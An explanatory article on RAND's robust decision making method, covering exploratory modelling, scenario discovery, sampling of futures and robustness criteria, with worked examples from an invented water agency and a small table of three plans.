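# Scenario discovery and vulnerability analysis in robust decision making

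## What robust decision making is for

Robust decision making (RDM) is a method for choosing a course of action when people cannot agree on how likely different futures are. Researchers at the RAND Corporation, a policy research institute, developed it from the early 1990s onwards, and analysts have since applied it to water supply, flood risk, energy and defence. Analysts run a computer model of a proposed strategy's consequences under hundreds or thousands of different assumptions about the future, then look for the conditions that separate the runs in which the strategy succeeds from those in which it fails. In RDM, a strategy is any course of action under test, including rules for changing it later. A future is one complete set of values for the model's uncertain inputs, and the ensemble is the whole collection of futures.

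Robust decision making suits decisions made under what its developers call deep uncertainty. Lempert, Popper and Bankes (2003), in *Shaping the Next One Hundred Years*, use the term where analysts do not know, or the parties to a decision cannot agree on, which model describes the system, what probabilities to give its key variables, or how to value the outcomes. Lempert, Popper and colleagues (2013), in *Making Good Decisions Without Predictions*, kept only the first two conditions, which they describe as how actions lead to consequences and how likely future events are. Dropping the third makes little difference, since analysts can deal with a dispute over values by scoring every model run on more than one measure. Unlike a car insurer with decades of claims records, a water agency deciding today how much rain to plan for in 2060 faces deep uncertainty.

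### Two orders of work

Most quantitative advice follows an order that RAND's researchers call predict-then-act. Analysts first list the possible futures and settle on a probability for each. They then work out how well each strategy would do in each future and recommend the one with the best probability-weighted average. If pⱼ is the probability of future j and uᵢⱼ is the value of strategy i in that future, this is the strategy with the largest sum Σⱼ pⱼuᵢⱼ. Lempert and colleagues grant that this is the only logically consistent way to decide when its assumptions hold.

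The difficulty is that people can disagree about the probabilities pⱼ and so rank the same plans differently. Suppose a town must choose between a cheap water plan, worth 10 in a wet future and 0 in a dry one, and a costlier plan worth 6 if wet and 5 if dry. If p is the chance of a wet future, the cheap plan has an expected value of 10p and the costlier plan 6p + 5(1 − p), or p + 5. The cheap plan therefore ranks higher whenever p is above 5/9, about 56 percent. A councillor who puts the chance of a wet future at 70 percent and another who puts it at 50 percent will rank the plans in opposite orders, even though both have calculated correctly. Lempert and colleagues also point out that people know which assumptions favour which policies, and can be expected to pick the probabilities that support the position they already hold. The result is gridlock over the forecast. If one forecast does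 prevail, the danger is overconfidence, because the town will have a plan designed for a future that may not occur.

Robust decision making reverses the order. Analysts first look for the conditions in which a plan fails, and only then does anyone have to say how likely those conditions are. In the town's case, they would report that the cheap plan fails in a dry future and is the better bet only for someone who puts the chance of a wet one above 5/9. Both councillors can accept this finding and may still vote differently, but they now know what they disagree about. *Agreeing on Robust Decisions* (Kalra, Hallegatte and colleagues, 2014) takes its title from this aim, which is for the parties to agree on a decision without having to settle their disagreement about the assumptions.

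A dispute over terrorism insurance in the United States shows the difference the order can make. After the attacks of September 11, 2001, Congress promised to compensate insurers for losses from very large attacks if they kept selling coverage. When the law came up for renewal in 2007, the Congressional Budget Office and the Treasury estimated that it would cost taxpayers money. Both had assumed that without the law Congress would pay nothing to uninsured owners after a large attack. RAND's analysts varied that payment from 0 to 100 percent of uninsured losses and ran their model over thousands of combinations of 17 uncertain inputs. Two inputs best distinguished the runs in which the law saved money from the rest: the likelihood of an attack causing more than $40 billion in losses, and the share of uninsured losses that Congress would cover. Contrary to the official estimates, the law saved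 taxpayers money at almost any share above zero.

Congress renewed the law, and Lempert and colleagues say the analysis played a significant part in the debate. They are describing their own institution's work, however, and the renewal alone does not prove that the analysis had this influence. The case does show that such an analysis can still use probabilities. The team plotted the likelihood of a large attack as a multiple of an insurance modelling firm's estimate, so that a legislator could see how wrong the firm would have to be before the conclusion changed. Where forecasts are accurate and undisputed, forecasting first and then choosing a policy is simpler and sufficient.

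### From combat models to exploratory modelling

Robust decision making grew out of an argument at RAND about what computer models are good for. In the early 1980s RAND was working hard on combat simulations, which it hoped would guide decisions about weapons and strategy. In April 1982, Argentine forces landed on the Falkland Islands and a British task force began the long voyage south. Everyone knew which forces each side would field, so RAND staff who distrusted the simulations saw a fair test and challenged the modellers to predict the war before the fleet arrived. The modellers declined, saying that their models were meant to provide insight, not predictions. The sceptics questioned the value of insight from a model whose predictions nobody trusted.

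RAND's researchers took about a decade to work out a proper reply to the sceptics. In *Six (or So) Things You Can Do with a Bad Model*, Hodges (1991) accepted the sceptics' premise that the central combat models were almost entirely unvalidated and that most would stay that way. He argued that the models could still be useful, and described six legitimate ways to use them.

Bankes (1992), in *Exploratory Modeling and the Use of Simulation for Policy Analysis*, uses an invented story to explain why large policy simulations can fail. The Joint Chiefs of Staff commission a simulation so complete that it runs to several million lines of code and needs hundreds of thousands of input values. Only a few cases are ever run, critics find plainly unrealistic outputs, and each repair makes the program larger. Eventually the project collapses and work begins on its successor. Bankes argues that the real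 fault is that such a model can't be checked against experiments, rather than its size. Very large programs that simulate wind tunnels and nuclear explosions have worked well, but engineers can test those experimentally. A model of World War III can't be tested this way because nobody can stage the war repeatedly and compare the results.

Bankes's remedy was to treat each run as a computational experiment that shows what would follow if a given set of guesses were true. A single run is worth very little as a forecast, but a large number of runs can support an argument, either because a conclusion holds under every plausible set of guesses tried or because one plausible run contradicts a claim that people had taken for common sense. Modellers usually treat sensitivity analysis, which varies the inputs to see how the outputs change, as a chore to leave to the end, but Bankes considers it the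 main result.

RAND's *Exploratory Modeling for Policy Analysis* (1993), also by Bankes, established the distinction between consolidative and exploratory modelling. A consolidative model combines the known facts into a single surrogate for the real system, and its users treat its output as a prediction. Exploratory modelling uses many runs to trace what different assumptions imply. The same program can often serve both purposes, so an agency with an old forecasting model may not need a new one, though it does need to run the old one many more times and interpret the results differently.

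The dispute over *The Limits to Growth*, the 1972 study that projected a collapse of the world economy within a century, illustrates the problem with relying on a single model. Critics complained that the study's model, World3, left out prices and markets and assumed too little technical progress. Lempert and colleagues observe that the same complaint could be made about any single model of the distant future, since no test can show that its builders chose the right structure. Exploratory modelling does not avoid this problem entirely, because its runs cannot show an effect that all of its models leave out.

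Other RAND researchers contributed the practice of starting from a plan. In *Assumption-Based Planning*, Dewar, Builder and colleagues (1993) describe a technique they developed for the US Army, whose planners were trying to look 30 years ahead by extending current trends. With the Cold War over, no single extension looked likely enough to plan on. The technique instead has planners list the assumptions in their existing plan, which they can know, and work out which could fail within the planning period. They then choose signposts (events that would warn of a failure), shaping actions (to keep an assumption true) and hedging actions (to prepare for its failure).

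*Assumption-Based Planning*, Dewar's later book on the technique, calls an assumption load-bearing if the plan's success rests heavily on it. The dangerous assumptions are both load-bearing and vulnerable, and they are often unstated. In 1987 his team found that a proposed military doctrine rested on the unstated assumption that the United States would keep its lead in sophisticated long-range weapons. The assumption was reasonable but far from certain, and the doctrine's drafters revised it to address the point openly. Robust decision making adopted signposts and hedging actions almost unchanged. Its adaptive strategies consist of near-term actions, signposts to watch, and further actions to take if the signposts appear. Assumption-based planning lacked computation. A group around a table can imagine one assumption failing, or perhaps two, but it will struggle with a plan that fails only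 when three moderate changes coincide.

These lines of work came together in the early 1990s. Lempert and Popper recall that one of them was studying climate change and the other how eastern Europe's communist economies were moving to markets, while Bankes, a computer scientist, was asking how imperfect models could inform decisions about the next war. Their joint 2003 book set out the approach at length, using global sustainable development as its example. The approach has four principles: consider a large and varied ensemble of scenarios, seek robust strategies instead of optimal ones, make them adaptive, and let people explore the results interactively. A robust strategy does well, compared with the alternatives, over a wide range of futures, though analysts measure "well" in several competing ways.

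In this scheme, people propose strategies and use the computer to search for futures in which those strategies fail. Each search that finds no such future strengthens the case for the strategy. Lempert and colleagues suggest that if the ensemble is varied enough, it will most likely contain something close to the future that actually occurs, so whatever holds across the ensemble will hold in reality. This reasoning depends on the ensemble being varied enough, which nobody can check in advance.

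### Scenarios found after the runs

Planners usually use "scenario" to mean a story about the future that a group writes before any analysis. In one common method, the group meets in a workshop, names the decision at stake, lists the forces that could affect it, and ranks them by importance and uncertainty. It then writes three or four stories based on the top few forces, gives each a memorable name, and tests its policies against them. Such stories are useful. Shell's managers, for example, are said to have reacted more nimbly to the fall in oil prices of the early 1980s because they had already thought through a story in which it happened.

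Lempert and colleagues nevertheless call the choice of any small set of stories "ultimately arbitrary". A complex future could unfold in far too many ways for three or four stories to cover, and the logic a group uses to pick them will bias the conclusions. The Intergovernmental Panel on Climate Change, for instance, sorted 40 emissions scenarios into four families along two driving forces, and because the work was a United Nations consensus document, it included no deeply unpleasant future. People also prefer stories that turn on one dramatic event, which makes slow-building problems easy to miss. The workshop method also offers no systematic way to compare policies across the stories. Dewar adds that scenarios commissioned from outside consultants are often beautifully researched but hard to connect to the plan under consideration.

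In robust decision making, a scenario is a set of futures, described by a few conditions, in which a particular strategy fails. Analysts identify it after testing the strategy. For example, the 2005 long-range plan of Southern California's Inland Empire Utilities Agency, a wholesale water supplier, did not account for climate change. RAND's analysts tested the plan in 200 futures that differed in six uncertain inputs. The agency counted the plan as failing if its total cost, including the cost of shortages, was at least 20 percent above the original best estimate, which happened in about 120 of the futures. A statistical search then identified the scenario as three conditions that had to coincide to produce the high costs: a decline of 10 percent or more in precipitation, a drop of 3 percent or more in the amount of precipitation reaching the aquifers, and a larger than expected effect of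 climate change on imported water.

No one picked that combination beforehand, and another analyst with the same runs could check it. This answers much of the charge of arbitrariness, but people still chose the six inputs, the range of each, and the 20 percent threshold. A different threshold would have given a different scenario. Failure in 120 of the 200 futures also doesn't mean a 60 percent chance of failure, unless all 200 are equally likely.

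In the 2003 book, a "scenario" is one future paired with one strategy, so an ensemble holds hundreds to millions of them. The word now usually means a region that analysts find after the runs.

### The steps as a loop

An analysis goes through five steps, and usually more than once.

1. Frame the decision, which produces an agreed list of goals, candidate strategies and uncertainties, and a model that connects them.
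2. Run each strategy in the futures of the ensemble, which produces a database of results.
3. Find the vulnerabilities, usually with a search algorithm called PRIM, which produces one or more scenarios in which a strategy fails.
4. Compare the strategies across those scenarios, which produces a statement of what the parties gain and give up by choosing one over another.
5. Redesign, which produces new or amended strategies, often adaptive ones, to send back through the runs.

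Published accounts divide the work differently. Lempert and colleagues describe four steps, with redesign as a return to the first. Analysts do not have to follow the steps in order. If the third step shows that a strategy fails only under conditions that everyone finds absurd, it may be sensible to go straight back to the framing and ask whether the ranges were too wide or the goals too strict. The parties stop when they have a strategy they are willing to adopt.

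The second round of analysis mattered most at the Inland Empire agency. The analysts kept the 2005 plan's near-term actions and added a rule that every five years the agency would compare projected supply with demand and take corrective action if the gap had passed a set threshold. With this rule alone, the plan failed in about 30 futures, down from about 120. Adding every near-term improvement under consideration would have removed nearly all the failures, but the agency judged that too hard to carry out. It chose the adaptive plan with extra water recycling and more storage of surplus water for dry years, and this plan still failed in 25 futures.

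## Framing the decision and generating the futures

An analysis can find only the failures that its model and inputs allow, so its findings depend heavily on how analysts frame the decision. RAND's researchers organise this work in a table called XLRM, which Lempert and colleagues used to structure discussions with experts and to keep track of their own material. X stands for exogenous uncertainties, the factors that decision-makers cannot control. L stands for policy levers, the actions they can take. R stands for relationships, the model that links actions and uncertainties to results, and M stands for the measures by which people judge those results. Steinmann (2018), in *Behavior-Based Scenario Discovery*, writes the scheme as M = f(X, L), where f is the model.

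Here is the table for an invented water agency, Alder Valley, which is planning for 2050. Volumes are in millions of cubic metres a year.

| Element | Alder Valley's entries |
|---|---|
| X, uncertainties | Change in rainfall (r), from −30 to +10 percent; growth in demand (g), from 0 to 40 percent; share of contracted imports that arrives (m), from 60 to 100 percent |
| L, levers | A recycling plant yielding 10; a larger reservoir; rebates for water-saving appliances; a review every five years that can trigger more building |
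| R, relationships | Supply = 60(1 + r) + 40m, plus whatever the levers add; demand = 80(1 + g) |
| M, measures | Shortage or surplus in 2050; total cost to customers |

The strategy under test is to build only the recycling plant, so supply is 60(1 + r) + 40m + 10. Two lines of arithmetic are enough to show how the method works, though a real agency would simulate its reservoirs and pipes month by month.

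Whether a factor belongs under X or L depends on who is deciding. Imports are an uncertainty for Alder Valley but a lever for the regional supplier that sells them. In their study of global sustainable development, Lempert and colleagues listed the values and abilities of future decision-makers under X because nobody today controls them.

They chose their other uncertainties by reading the arguments of rival camps and extracting the assumptions, often unstated, on which each relied. Pessimists and optimists about growth differed largely over whether innovation would cut pollution per unit of output faster than the economy expanded, so the table includes the rate of that reduction. An agency can do the same by asking opponents of the recycling plant what would have to happen for the plant to be a waste of money.

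The table also changes as the work proceeds. The sustainability study began with a single lever, a tax on pollution, and later added limits on emissions growth and a provision for relaxing them. Analysts can recommend only the actions listed under L, and Lempert and colleagues say that the study's short list was the main reason their results could not support actual policy recommendations.

### Drawing the futures

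Analysts next set the lowest and highest plausible values for each uncertainty. Lempert and colleagues count a future as plausible if no available information refutes it. They advise including doubtful cases, because analysts can delete absurd futures later but can't learn from futures they never ran.

The obvious way to cover the ranges is a grid, but grids grow too fast. Four values for each of three inputs make 64 futures, and four values for each of ten inputs make more than a million. Purely random draws avoid the explosion but leave gaps by chance. Most analysts therefore use Latin hypercube sampling, which *Scenario Discovery for Urban Planning* (2025) describes as the most common choice for this work. It goes as follows:

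1. Choose the number of futures, N.
2. Divide the range of each input into N equal intervals.
3. Draw one value at random from each interval.
4. Shuffle each input's list of values separately, then read across the lists to form the futures.

With N = 4, Alder Valley's rainfall intervals are −30 to −20 percent, −20 to −10, −10 to 0, and 0 to +10. One draw from each might give −27, −14, −6 and +3. After the same procedure for demand and imports, and a shuffle, the four futures could be these:

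| Future | Rainfall | Demand growth | Imports arriving | Supply with the plant | Demand | Result |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | −27% | 22% | 88% | 89.0 | 97.6 | Short by 8.6 |
| 2 | −14% | 4% | 65% | 87.6 | 83.2 | Surplus of 4.4 |
| 3 | −6% | 38% | 95% | 104.4 | 110.4 | Short by 6.0 |
| 4 | +3% | 17% | 72% | 100.6 | 93.6 | Surplus of 7.0 |

The four futures include each quarter of each input's range exactly once, and would still do so with ten inputs. But they cannot cover every combination. For instance, none of them has both very low rainfall and very low imports.

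Analysts can exclude combinations that contradict what is already known. Lempert and colleagues give the examples of physical laws, accounts that must balance, and inputs that can never be large when certain others are small. Analysts can also check the model against the past. If Alder Valley's model had an uncertain input for how strongly rivers respond to rainfall, the agency could run the model over the last 30 years and discard any value that empties a reservoir that in fact stayed half full. However, a relationship that held for 30 years may not hold in a hotter climate, and requiring a strict match to the record removes the futures in which it breaks down.

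Constraints like these can leave an oddly shaped space that a Latin hypercube does not fit well. Analysts can instead use a search algorithm to look for the set of futures that differ most from one another while satisfying every constraint. RAND did this in an early study of carbon taxes and technology subsidies, which ended with 1,611 futures that all reproduced the economic record from 1950 to 2000. Analysts can also select from existing projections. For its current decision on the Colorado River, the US Bureau of Reclamation used statistical subsampling to choose 400 streamflow sequences from five collections.

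### How many runs are enough

McPhail, Maier and colleagues (2020) say in *Impact of Scenario Selection on Robustness* that ensembles in water research usually contain roughly 100 to 15,000 futures. The number can be far higher when the model runs quickly. *Exploratory Modeling & Scenario Discovery* (Doss-Gollin, 2026), a university lecture, describes a study that ran a simple model of climate and the economy 5.2 million times.

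The right number of futures depends on what the analysts want from the runs. Bonham (2023), in *Empowering Participatory Decision Making Under Deep Uncertainty*, tested how many it takes to rank strategies reliably. He ranked 463 operating policies for Lake Mead, the largest reservoir on the Colorado River, by performance in 500 futures. He then repeated the ranking with subsets of 50 to 450 futures, 30 subsets of each size, and checked whether the order stayed almost the same. When he scored policies by the share of futures in which they met a fixed standard, 50 to 300 futures were enough, depending on the standard. When he scored them by regret, which is how far a policy falls short of the best available one in the same future, it took about 400. For regret over the worst single-year shortage, even 450 futures often did not reproduce the order.

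The figure of 50 is low because it came from a limit on annual shortages that many of the policies could not exceed by design, which left them tied for first place in every subset. Bonham also treated the ranking from all 500 futures as correct, so the experiment cannot show whether 500 was enough. The saving in computing time still matters, because an earlier analysis of the same river took two months of continuous computing. He also found that the average spacing between neighbouring futures was a good guide to how well a subset would do on five of his six scores. Analysts can calculate this spacing before running the model, but nobody yet knows whether the relationship holds for other systems.

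Finding the conditions under which a plan fails can take more runs than ranking does, because the failures may occupy a small part of the input space. Suppose a plan fails only when three inputs are each in the worst fifth of their range. Those failures fill 0.2 × 0.2 × 0.2, or 0.8 percent, of the space. An ensemble of 200 futures would include one or two of them, too few to describe the conditions, and an ensemble of 2,000 would include about 16.

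Models that behave abruptly need even more runs. Steinmann disagrees with earlier guidance that sampling the ends of each range and a few points between them is usually enough. He notes that in models with interacting feedback loops, a small change in an input can change the result disproportionately, and a coarse sample can miss this. Sampling in two rounds can reduce the number of runs needed. *Scenario Discovery for Urban Planning* proposes using the regions found in the first round to decide where to place the next runs.

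### Why a count of futures is not a probability

If the Alder Valley agency drew many thousands of futures from the ranges in its table, the recycling plan would fail in half of them. If the agency then lowered the upper limit on demand growth from 40 to 20 percent and drew again, the plan would fail in about 21 percent. The failure rate would drop only because the second sample excludes the futures in which most of the failures occurred.

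A Latin hypercube with equal intervals puts the same number of futures in each interval of a range, regardless of how likely anyone thinks each interval is. Reading "fails in half the futures" as "has a 50 percent chance of failing" treats that even spread as a forecast. Two-round sampling makes the misreading worse because analysts concentrate the second batch of runs in the regions that interest them.

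People with views on the odds can apply them afterwards, without new runs. For example, a councillor might accept the sampling of rainfall and imports but give demand growth above 20 percent only a one in ten chance. The plan fails in about 21 percent of the futures below that threshold and 79 percent of those above it, so this councillor would put the chance of failure at 0.9 × 21 + 0.1 × 79, or about 27 percent. Lempert and colleagues recommend introducing probabilities late, when only a few uncertainties still matter, and then checking how far off they could be, as in the terrorism insurance study.

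### Ranges that are too narrow

The range of futures tested can determine which plan performs better. McPhail and colleagues cite an airport planning experiment in which a fixed plan beat an adaptive one when the futures covered a narrow range of demand, but lost when they covered a wide one. This is to be expected, since flexibility costs money and is only worth it if conditions change a good deal. A planner who prefers the fixed plan can therefore get that result by choosing narrow ranges, without changing the model.

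The clearest sign that the ranges are too narrow is a plan that never fails. A plan that fails only at the very edge of a range is also a clear sign, because it probably fails beyond that range too. Past observations that fall outside the range are another sign. The simplest check is to widen the suspect range, run the ensemble again and see whether the ranking of the plans changes.

I would not call wider ranges free, even so.

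Doubling the ranges of three inputs makes the space eight times as large, so the same 1,000 futures cover it an eighth as densely. The wider ranges will also include futures that no participant takes seriously, and a plan's failures in those futures may distract from the failures that people could act on.

### Inputs that move together

A Latin hypercube shuffles each input's list of values separately, which treats the inputs as independent. Analysts seldom discuss this assumption at length, but *Low-regret Strategies for Energy Systems Planning in a Highly Uncertain Future* (2025) states it explicitly. Its inputs include prices and demands, which are unlikely to be independent because high prices usually reduce demand.

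In Alder Valley, a regional drought could cut local rainfall and imports at once. With independent sampling, about 25 futures in 400 have both inputs in their worst quarter. If the two were perfectly correlated, 100 would. The plan fails in half of all futures either way, but when demand grows by less than 10 percent, it fails in about 9 percent of futures under independent sampling and 20 percent under perfect correlation. An agency that assumed independence would overestimate how well holding down demand protects it.

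The effect also appears in a real basin. *Can exploratory modeling of water scarcity vulnerabilities and robustness be scenario neutral?* compared four ways of sampling water conditions for users in the Colorado River Basin: one centred on recent history, one based on climate projections, one based on reconstructions of the distant past, and one broad enough to span the other three. The most important factors and the ranking of users by robustness both differed between the samples. An agency could therefore choose the wrong factors to monitor.

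McPhail and colleagues studied a standard textbook problem about a town that pollutes a lake. Changing the set of futures greatly altered each strategy's robustness score but had little effect on the strategies' ranking. That is reassuring for anyone who only needs a ranking, but the lake problem is a simplified case with five uncertain inputs, and the ranking was less stable in the Colorado and airport cases.

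Analysts can check for false independence by plotting past values of the inputs against each other in pairs and asking whether any of them share a cause. They can then sample the cause itself, here the severity of a regional drought, and derive rainfall and imports from it. This requires estimating how strong the link is. If the strength of the link is also in dispute, analysts add it as another row under X.

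### Disagreement about the model itself

Doss-Gollin separates parametric uncertainty, where people agree on the equations but not on the numbers in them, from structural uncertainty, where they disagree about the equations. He adds sampling uncertainty, which comes from a short record of a variable process, such as 30 years of storm surges. More data or better sampling reduces sampling uncertainty but never removes it.

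Structural uncertainty is the hardest to handle, and Steinmann criticises the established practice of representing it with a few parameters. In Alder Valley's model, local supply falls in proportion to rainfall. Suppose a geologist believes instead that the wells providing a quarter of that supply will run dry once rainfall has dropped by 20 percent. In a future with rainfall down 21 percent, demand up 10 percent and 90 percent of imports arriving, the original model gives a surplus of about 5 and the geologist's gives a shortage of about 6. Varying the 60 in the supply equation will not reproduce the sudden drop she expects, because it shifts supply smoothly across all futures.

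Analysts can look for this fault by asking the experts who distrust the model to describe a future that worries them, and then trying to make the model produce it. If no setting of the inputs produces that future, the dispute is about structure. The remedy is to run several models and treat the choice between them as another uncertainty. Lempert and colleagues warn that this is harder to automate than varying parameters. It also multiplies the number of runs. Three models, four strategies and 1,000 futures make 12,000 runs, which at five minutes each would occupy one computer for about six weeks. Someone also has to build and maintain the extra models.

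### Searching for counter-examples

Analysts can test a conclusion drawn from any sample by using an algorithm to search for a future that contradicts it. Suppose Alder Valley's staff conclude from a small ensemble that the recycling plan fails only if demand grows. If they held growth at zero and searched over the other two inputs, they would soon find that the plan also fails when rainfall is down 30 percent and less than 70 percent of imports arrive. The search should include inputs that the analysts had fixed at a best guess, since an ordinary sample never varies those.

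Such searches can take thousands of extra runs, and they tend to return extreme futures that people must then judge for plausibility. A search that finds nothing does not prove that there is nothing to find, because the algorithm can only try futures that the model can produce. Lempert and colleagues therefore also ask participants to propose surprises, which the analysts add to the model, rebuilding part of it if necessary.

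## Scoring strategies and defining failure

The model runs produce a table with a row for each strategy, a column for each future and a number in every cell. Analysts then have to decide which numbers count as failures. To rank the strategies, they also have to reduce each row, which may hold thousands of numbers, to a single score. Neither choice follows from the model, and different reasonable choices put different strategies first.

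Three plans and four futures are enough to show this. The numbers are utilities, so higher is better.

| Plan | Future 1 | Future 2 | Future 3 | Future 4 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| A | 10 | 10 | 10 | 0 |
| B | 6 | 6 | 6 | 6 |
| C | 9 | 9 | 8 | 3 |

Plan A is the best choice in three futures and worthless in the fourth. Plan B is mediocre in all four. Plan C is nearly as good as A in the first three and has a little value in the fourth.

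### Absolute scores and regret

An absolute measure uses these numbers unchanged. The regret of plan i in future j is rᵢⱼ = maxₖ uₖⱼ − uᵢⱼ, the highest utility that any listed plan achieves in that future minus plan i's own utility. The highest scores in the four futures are 10, 10, 10 and 6.

| Plan | Future 1 | Future 2 | Future 3 | Future 4 | Largest regret |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| A | 0 | 0 | 0 | 6 | 6 |
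| B | 4 | 4 | 4 | 0 | 4 |
| C | 1 | 1 | 2 | 3 | 3 |

Analysts can also set a threshold on either kind of score and record only whether a plan passes. *Robustness Metrics* (McPhail, Maier and colleagues, 2018) matches these options to the decision. A city's water supply has to meet demand, so a pass-or-fail threshold suits it. If the city is mainly worried about paying for pipes and plants it turns out not to need, regret over cost is the better measure. An agency restoring a stream on a fixed budget may want the most ecological benefit it can get, and can use the absolute scores.

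Regret is also useful when the futures differ so much that absolute scores mostly reflect how favorable each future was. No plan scores above 6 in future 4, so an absolute standard of 7 would fail all three plans there and give no help in choosing between them. Regret shows that B did as well there as any plan on the list. But zero regret only means that no other plan did better, so a plan can have zero regret in a future where residents run out of water.

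Some analysts measure regret as the difference from the best available score and others as a fraction of that score, and the two measures can favor different strategies. Strategy C has the smallest worst regret in points, but it loses 3 out of a possible 6 in future 4, or 50 percent. Strategy B never loses more than 40 percent, which is the smallest worst regret in percentage terms.

Regret also depends on which other plans are on the list. Suppose someone proposes plan D, worth 12 in future 4 and nothing in the other three. The best available score in future 4 rises from 6 to 12, and the largest regrets become 12 for A, 6 for B, 9 for C and 10 for D. B now beats C, although neither plan has changed and few people would choose D. Each round of redesign in robust decision making adds strategies, so analysts have to recalculate the regret of the old ones. Eker and Kwakkel (2017), in *Including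 robustness considerations in the search phase of Many-Objective Robust Decision Making*, define zero regret as the best value that an optimal policy could obtain in each future. This baseline doesn't change when the list does, but analysts need to estimate the optimum for every future.

### Five criteria, three winners

Decision theorists have proposed several rules for choosing without probabilities. In the formulas below, n is the number of futures, t is a threshold, and α is a number between 0 and 1 that expresses the decision-maker's optimism.

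| Criterion | Score for plan i | A | B | C | First |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Wald, or maximin | minⱼ uᵢⱼ, highest wins | 0 | 6 | 3 | B |
| Savage, or minimax regret | maxⱼ rᵢⱼ, lowest wins | 6 | 4 | 3 | C |
| Hurwicz | α maxⱼ uᵢⱼ + (1 − α) minⱼ uᵢⱼ, highest wins | 10α | 6 | 3 + 6α | Depends on α |
| Laplace, or equal weights | (1/n) Σⱼ uᵢⱼ, highest wins | 7.5 | 6 | 7.25 | A |
| Starr's domain criterion, utility of at least 6 | Share of futures with uᵢⱼ ≥ t, highest wins | 3 of 4 | 4 of 4 | 3 of 4 | B |
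| Starr's domain criterion, regret of at most 3 | Share of futures with rᵢⱼ ≤ t, highest wins | 3 of 4 | 1 of 4 | 4 of 4 | C |

Wald's rule ranks plans only by their worst case, and Savage's only by their worst regret. Hurwicz's rule combines the best case with the worst, using a weight α. In this table, B ranks first when α is below 0.5, C when it is between 0.5 and 0.75, and A when it is above 0.75. Laplace's rule treats all futures as equally likely and ranks plans by their average utility. Averaging regret instead gives the same order, because the average of the best available scores is the same for every plan.

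Robust decision making mostly uses some form of the domain criterion, which counts the futures in which a plan does well, because this is close to the method's own definition of a robust strategy. Any of the three plans can rank first, depending on what "does well" means. If it means being the best plan on the list, A ranks first, with three futures out of four. B ranks first if it means a utility of at least 6, and C if it means a regret of at most 3.

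Starr's own version compared strategies under every possible assignment of probabilities to the futures. It gave each assignment equal weight and favoured the strategy with the highest expected utility under the most assignments, as Mogensen and Thorstad (2022) explain in *Tough enough?*, a philosophical assessment of the decision rule behind robust decision making. In the example, A comes first under about 66 percent of assignments, C under 19 percent and B under 15 percent.

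Mogensen and Thorstad compare counting how often a strategy ranks first to plurality voting, in which each voter names one favourite. They compare counting how often it performs satisfactorily to approval voting, in which voters name every candidate they find acceptable. A well-known flaw of plurality voting is that similar options can split the vote and lose to a less popular one. Suppose 60 percent of voters prefer a mix of carbon taxes and subsidies and 40 percent prefer a tax alone. If a second, slightly different mix joins the ballot and the 60 percent split evenly, the tax wins with 40 percent to each mix's 30. A strategy can lose first places in the same way when analysts add minor variants of it, which they often do while redesigning. Counting satisfactory results avoids this as long as the threshold is loose enough for both variants to pass.

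The count ignores how badly a plan fails. With a standard of 6, A's score of 0 in future 4 and C's score of 3 are both failures. A decision-maker who cares about the difference needs a second measure, such as the size of the worst shortage.

Some analysts also favour plans whose results vary little across futures. Eker and Kwakkel use a common measure that divides the mean plus 1 by the standard deviation (a measure of spread) plus 1. B scores 7 on this measure, C about 2.4 and A about 1.6. A plan worth 2 in every future would score 3 and outrank C, even though C is better in all four futures. McPhail and colleagues acknowledge a related problem with combining the mean and the variance, and note that variance penalises better-than-average results as heavily as worse ones. Reporting the average and the spread separately is safer.

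### What happens when a future is repeated

If future 4 appears three times in the ensemble, making six futures in total, and nothing else changes, the averages become 5 for A, 6 for B and about 5.8 for C, so B replaces A in first place. If future 4 appears only twice, C ranks first with 6.4. Maximin still selects B and minimax regret still selects C, because repeating a future does not change any plan's worst result or largest regret.

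A score that weights all futures equally depends on how the analysts drew the sample. Widening the dry end of a rainfall range, for example, changes the average just as copying some of the futures would.

Counting the futures in which a strategy passes has the same weakness. Mogensen and Thorstad cite an early paper on robustness in planning, which noted that counting acceptable outcomes is equivalent to using Laplace's rule with a utility of 1 for an acceptable outcome and 0 for any other. In the example, B still meets the utility standard in every future and C the regret standard, so the winners under those two thresholds do not change. But the share of futures in which A has a utility of at least 6 falls from 75 to 50 percent, and A and B now tie on the number of futures in which each is best.

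Mogensen and Thorstad object in principle to counting all futures equally. People turn to robust decision making because they do not trust any single set of probabilities. But exactly one future will occur, so counting futures equally looks very much like giving each the same probability, a conclusion Mogensen and Thorstad find hard to avoid. The objection is serious for any analysis that recommends a strategy because it passes in the most futures. It is much weaker if analysts use the count only to locate failures and consider probabilities later.

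Worst-case measures are unaffected by repeated futures but very sensitive to single ones. If analysts add one future in which A scores 8, B 6 and C 3, C's largest regret rises from 3 to 5, B's stays at 4, and B becomes the choice under minimax regret. Including one doubtful extreme future can thus decide the result. Before relying on a worst-case measure, it is worth checking which future produced the worst case and whether anyone considers it plausible. McPhail and colleagues also include a milder version of minimax regret, which uses the 90th percentile of each plan's regrets instead of the largest.

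### Setting the failure threshold

Vulnerability analysis requires labelling each run a success or a failure, so the threshold between them matters even when nobody intends to rank the strategies. A small change in it can have a large effect. In the example with plans A, B and C, plan B meets a utility standard of 6 in every future but a standard of 7 in none.

The effect is more gradual in Alder Valley but still large. The recycling plan's failure rate falls from half of all futures to about 35 percent if the agency tolerates a shortage of up to 5 million cubic metres, and to about 22 percent if it tolerates up to 10 million.

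Some thresholds come from outside the analysis, such as a legal limit on pollution, a contract to deliver water or a fixed budget. Where there is no such limit, the agency can set the threshold at the point beyond which it would have to do something it badly wants to avoid. If Alder Valley could cover a shortage of 5 million cubic metres by asking people not to water their lawns, but would have to ration households beyond that, 5 million is a defensible threshold. Regret thresholds are harder to justify. Mogensen and Thorstad found no guidance in the literature on robust decision making about how small a "small" regret has to be, and presume that decision-makers must set the limit themselves.

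A stricter standard can favour a riskier plan, although McPhail and colleagues associate a demanding threshold with high risk aversion. Among plans A, B and C, the safe plan, B, scores best on the domain criterion at a standard of 6, but the gamble, A, scores best at 9 because only a gamble can reach 9 often. An agency that sets an ambitious target and counts how often each plan meets it may therefore choose the plan that fails worst.

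Most agencies care about more than one result, so they can require a plan to meet several standards and count a future as a failure if the plan misses any of them. This is sensible for ranking plans, but it can make the causes of failure harder to find. Suppose Alder Valley counts the recycling plan as failing either when the town runs short of water or when the plant stands idle after customers have paid for it. Shortages happen in dry futures with high demand, and idle plants in wet futures with low demand. No short list of conditions could describe both kinds of future together, so the agency would do better to analyse the two failures separately.

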